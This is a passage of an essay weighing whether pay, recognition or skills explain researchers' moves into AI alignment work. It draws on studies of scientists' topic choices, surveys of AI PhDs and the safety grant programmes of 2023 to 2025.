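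Recognition may be only part of that value, because publications will also help Marta get her next job. If she thinks that benefit is worth $15,000 a year, at least $25,000 remains for everything else she likes about publishing, such as recognition and the pleasure of sharing results. Stern's result is ambiguous in the same way, and it also includes the value of choosing one's own projects.

If Marta turned down a $240,000 job in image generation for a $200,000 job in alignment, she might have given up the $40,000 because she was concerned about extinction, and not because of what her colleagues think of her. Stern's study is good evidence that scientists want more from a job than pay, but it doesn't show that recognition decides their topics.

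### How much money it takes to change a topic

The US National Institutes of Health funds projects that biomedical scientists propose themselves, and also publishes calls for research on topics it has chosen. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses scientists' responses to these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change topic. Even a small change required a substantial amount.

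According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a fairly small change of direction, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That extra is three times the original amount, so the starting point was about $330,000 a year.

Scientists cared much more about how close a funding call was to their past work than about how much money it offered. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as large an effect on whether scientists applied as being at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets also attracted more applicants, but this effect was small by comparison.

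This counts against a simple version of the pay hypothesis, but it supports the skills hypothesis at least as well as the recognition one. A biologist who changes topic has to learn new methods, may need different equipment, and loses some of their standing among specialists in the old topic. Myers's estimate combines the effects of all three, so it can't be used to tell how much of the reluctance is about reputation. It also concerns research funds, and a scientist who wouldn't change topic for a larger grant might still do so for a larger salary.

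If alignment works the same way, a new safety grant will mainly attract people whose research is already close to its subject. A researcher who studies how fog affects image classifiers can apply to a programme on robustness without changing much. Moving to the mathematical theory of ideal agents would take far more retraining, and the same grant would probably not be enough. Gates's interviewees were also thinking of projects close to their current work. However, Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost of steering them.

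### Rewards for conventional and risky topics

Recognition can favour either familiar topics or new ones. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) analysed about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry, treating two chemicals as connected if they appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the connections in published articles repeated earlier ones, although the possible new connections far outnumbered the known ones.

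The team then sorted whole articles into three types and compared their citations.

| Type of project | Average citations | Chance of success needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known connections | 8.38 | Equal |
| Makes a new connection between known chemicals | 11.00 | 76% as high |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 65% as high |

The last column is calculated from the averages. A project's expected citations are its chance of producing an article multiplied by the average citations of such articles. A project with a new chemical therefore matches a repeat project in expected citations if its chance of success is 8.38/12.90, or 65%, of the repeat project's. Foster and colleagues think the real ratio is lower, so a scientist who wanted only citations would usually do better with familiar material. They could not check this directly, because failed projects leave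 no article to count.

Some scientists take more risks than this reasoning recommends, and Foster and colleagues think they are hoping for exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had made new connections and introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists. The explanation is plausible, but looking at prizewinners leaves out the scientists who took the same risks and failed. Winners may also have had better laboratories, which made failure easier to withstand.

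The same calculation gives a different answer for safety research. ETO's averages are 28 citations for safety articles and 16 for all AI articles, so a researcher who wanted only citations would gain by switching if safety projects were at least 57% as likely to succeed as other AI projects. Marta can't rely on this, because a few highly cited papers raise the safety average. But average citations for safety are not low, so if mainstream researchers are avoiding the field for the sake of recognition, they are more likely to be worried about getting papers accepted or about what colleagues will think.

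Machine learning had its own large change of topic after 2012, when deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, displaced older statistical methods. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in the decade before. For each year up to 2022, they scored from 0 to 100 how similar each researcher's new papers at these conferences were to their earlier ones. After 2013, a score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower.

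Researchers who stayed with their old subjects published more throughout the period than those who switched. They were cited less, but the gap was close to zero until 2015 and then grew for years. A student in Marta's position who switched would therefore publish fewer papers immediately, and any gain in citations might come after she had finished looking for a job. Bao and colleagues also found that prolific authors were less likely to switch, perhaps because they had more output to lose.

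These are correlations, and the evidence on citations is weaker than the evidence on output. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent member of each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year and had a citation rank only one point lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The study has no data on pay. Companies were competing hard for deep learning researchers over the same decade, so some of those who moved may have done so for the salaries. Nobody knows whether alignment will come to dominate the field as deep learning did.

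### How a star affects who enters a field

If recognition matters to researchers, they should also choose topics partly by what admired colleagues are doing. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared each scientist's subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive. Such a death usually has little to do with the state of the subfield, so any difference that appeared afterwards was probably due to the death.

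After the star died, the number of papers in the subfield by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years the rise made up for the fall. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

Few of the stars had the power over funding or journals to keep these outsiders out. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH funding panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. The most newcomers entered where the star had been most accomplished, and Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge these stars. Fewer newcomers entered where a star's collaborators had influence over funding or journals, though that evidence is only suggestive.

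The newcomers moved work into the star's subfield from other subjects, without publishing more in total or winning more NIH grants than before. This is hard to explain if they changed topic to increase their funding. But grants for work in the subfield rose along with the papers, so money may still have influenced their choice of subfield.

These results suggest that when an admired researcher like Yoshua Bengio takes up alignment, his students and co-authors may follow, while outsiders may prefer a field where they don't have to compete with him. An endorsement from someone who does little technical work on alignment might make the subject respectable without discouraging anyone. Azoulay and colleagues studied only the loss of stars, so their data don't directly support either prediction.

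### What AI researchers want from a job

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed people who had finished AI doctorates at leading US universities between 2014 and 2018. Of those invited, 254 people (11%) answered. Between 64% and 70% said that growth opportunities, colleagues and professional culture, research interests and technical challenges were each extremely important in a job. Salary and having a positive social impact were each extremely important to about half.

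Foreign graduates working in the United States were more likely than US citizens to include salary and benefits among up to five main considerations in choosing their first job after the doctorate (61% compared with 41%). Although respondents overall rated academic pay as unattractive, three quarters of them would consider a job in academia, and 68% would consider one at a large company.

This fits the view that AI researchers want more than money, but the list of factors did not include recognition. The two closest factors were colleagues and culture, and growth opportunities. Someone could value either without caring about prestige. People may also understate how much they care about salary, because interest in research sounds better.

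AI researchers' actual careers suggest a larger role for money. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. But companies also have far more computing power than universities, and universities have few permanent posts, so many of these graduates might have chosen industry even if it paid the same.

Economy Middle East's *AI talent in 2025* reports that in a more recent survey of 750 AI specialists, 68% rated compensation as important and 70% rated job security as important. G42, the AI company that published the survey, nevertheless concludes that pay matters less than cutting-edge projects and the freedom to experiment. As an employer, G42 has an interest in that conclusion. The respondents were also people with AI responsibilities at work, few of whom are likely to publish at NeurIPS.

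Neither survey included a question about choosing a topic. Someone who joins a company for the salary may still have a choice between its alignment team and its product team, and if both pay about the same, something other than pay will decide which one they join.

### Safety grants and the events of 2023

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a $20 million programme on the safety of machine learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. That December, OpenAI announced $10 million in alignment grants and encouraged people new to the subject to apply. It also offered graduate students one-year fellowships of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering up to £1 million per project.

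These programmes came too late to explain much of the first large increase in safety papers, which appeared at the 2024 conferences. Papers for ICLR 2024 were due in September 2023, before the NSF announced its first awards. OpenAI was still taking applications when the ICML deadline passed, and the NeurIPS deadline came only about three months after applications closed.

The grants were also small relative to the estimate in Myers's working paper that it takes an extra $1 million a year to shift one scientist's topic by a standard deviation. At that rate, the NSF and OpenAI money together would pay to shift 30 scientists for one year. Either machine learning researchers need far less money than biologists to change topic, or most of those who wrote the new papers had reasons other than the grants.

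Money could still have mattered in other ways. Researchers may start work on a subject when they hear of a coming grant, because applicants need early results to show. Companies were also hiring for their safety teams. Few safety papers in the LessWrong count had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder, but the count would miss a student whose supervisor paid them from a general grant.

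Both hypotheses predict growth in safety research after 2023. The endorsements by Hinton and Bengio, the first NSF awards and the OpenAI programme all came within eight months, soon after ChatGPT had given researchers a new system to study, so it is hard to separate their effects from each other or from ChatGPT's. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported AI safety research until FTX collapsed in November 2022. Safety research grew anyway, but ChatGPT came out the same month as the collapse, so this growth isn't useful evidence against the pay hypothesis.

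One way to test the recognition hypothesis would be to compare Bengio's and LeCun's earlier co-authors. Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides on existential risk in 2023, but both groups of co-authors lived through the same events and could apply for the same public grants. It would support the hypothesis if Bengio's co-authors have since turned to safety more often than LeCun's, after allowing for what each group worked on before. The comparison would have to leave out people whom Bengio has paid from his own safety funding, since they had a financial reason to follow him.

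Grants create a similar difficulty because they bring prestige as well as money. An expert panel has judged the winner's proposal better than the others, and a hiring committee will see the award on the winner's CV. If applicants who narrowly won a safety grant went on to write more safety papers than those who narrowly missed one, the reason might be the prestige rather than the money.

A funder could separate the effects of money and recognition by randomly assigning 200 applicants of similar quality to four groups of 50. The first group would receive $100,000 each and have their awards announced. The second would receive the same sum on condition that they keep it off their CVs. The third would receive a public commendation without money, and the fourth would receive nothing. Two years later, the funder would count each group's safety papers to see whether money without prestige brings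 people into the field. The grants would cost $10 million, the same as OpenAI's programme.

### How far findings from biology apply

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where scientists collaborate differently. Industry pay also differs between machine learning and biology, which could lead researchers in the two fields to make opposite choices even if they wanted the same things. In the invented example, Marta valued publishing at between $40,000 and $70,000 a year. She would turn down a secretive employer that offered $20,000 more than its rival, as a biologist might, but accept one that offered $200,000 more. Stern's biologists may value publishing as much as AI researchers do but seldom get an offer large enough to outweigh it.

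High pay could therefore strongly influence whether AI researchers work in universities or companies. Its effect on their choice of topic depends on whether some topics pay better than others. If companies pay alignment researchers much less than people who improve products, the lower pay will keep researchers away from alignment. If they pay both groups the same, researchers can follow their interests, worries or hopes of recognition without losing income. Salary figures by research topic would help show which is the case, but the surveys by Aiken and colleagues and G42 don't provide them.

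Changing topic is probably easier in machine learning than in biology. A biologist may need new equipment and years to learn a technique, while someone who trains image generators can use much of the same software to study how language models hide information. Bao and colleagues found what they consider a low average similarity, 41 out of 100, between authors' new papers and their earlier ones. Myers's figure of $1 million is therefore probably too high for a move into the more conventional parts of safety research, though perhaps not for the most theoretical parts.

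Computing power may be the larger expense. *Towards Industrial Convergence* describes a wide gap in computing resources between companies and universities, and some alignment experiments need very capable models. An academic may be unable to run these experiments without a grant or a company's help. In that case, the researcher needs money to enter the field, even if money is no part of why they want to.

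Myers's result on similarity seems the most likely of the findings from biology to hold for machine learning. Much of the recent growth in safety papers has been in attacks on chatbots and defences against those attacks, which require fairly ordinary machine learning skills. If Myers's result holds, funders and admired researchers will both find it easier to bring people into this work than into the parts of safety research that need unfamiliar methods.
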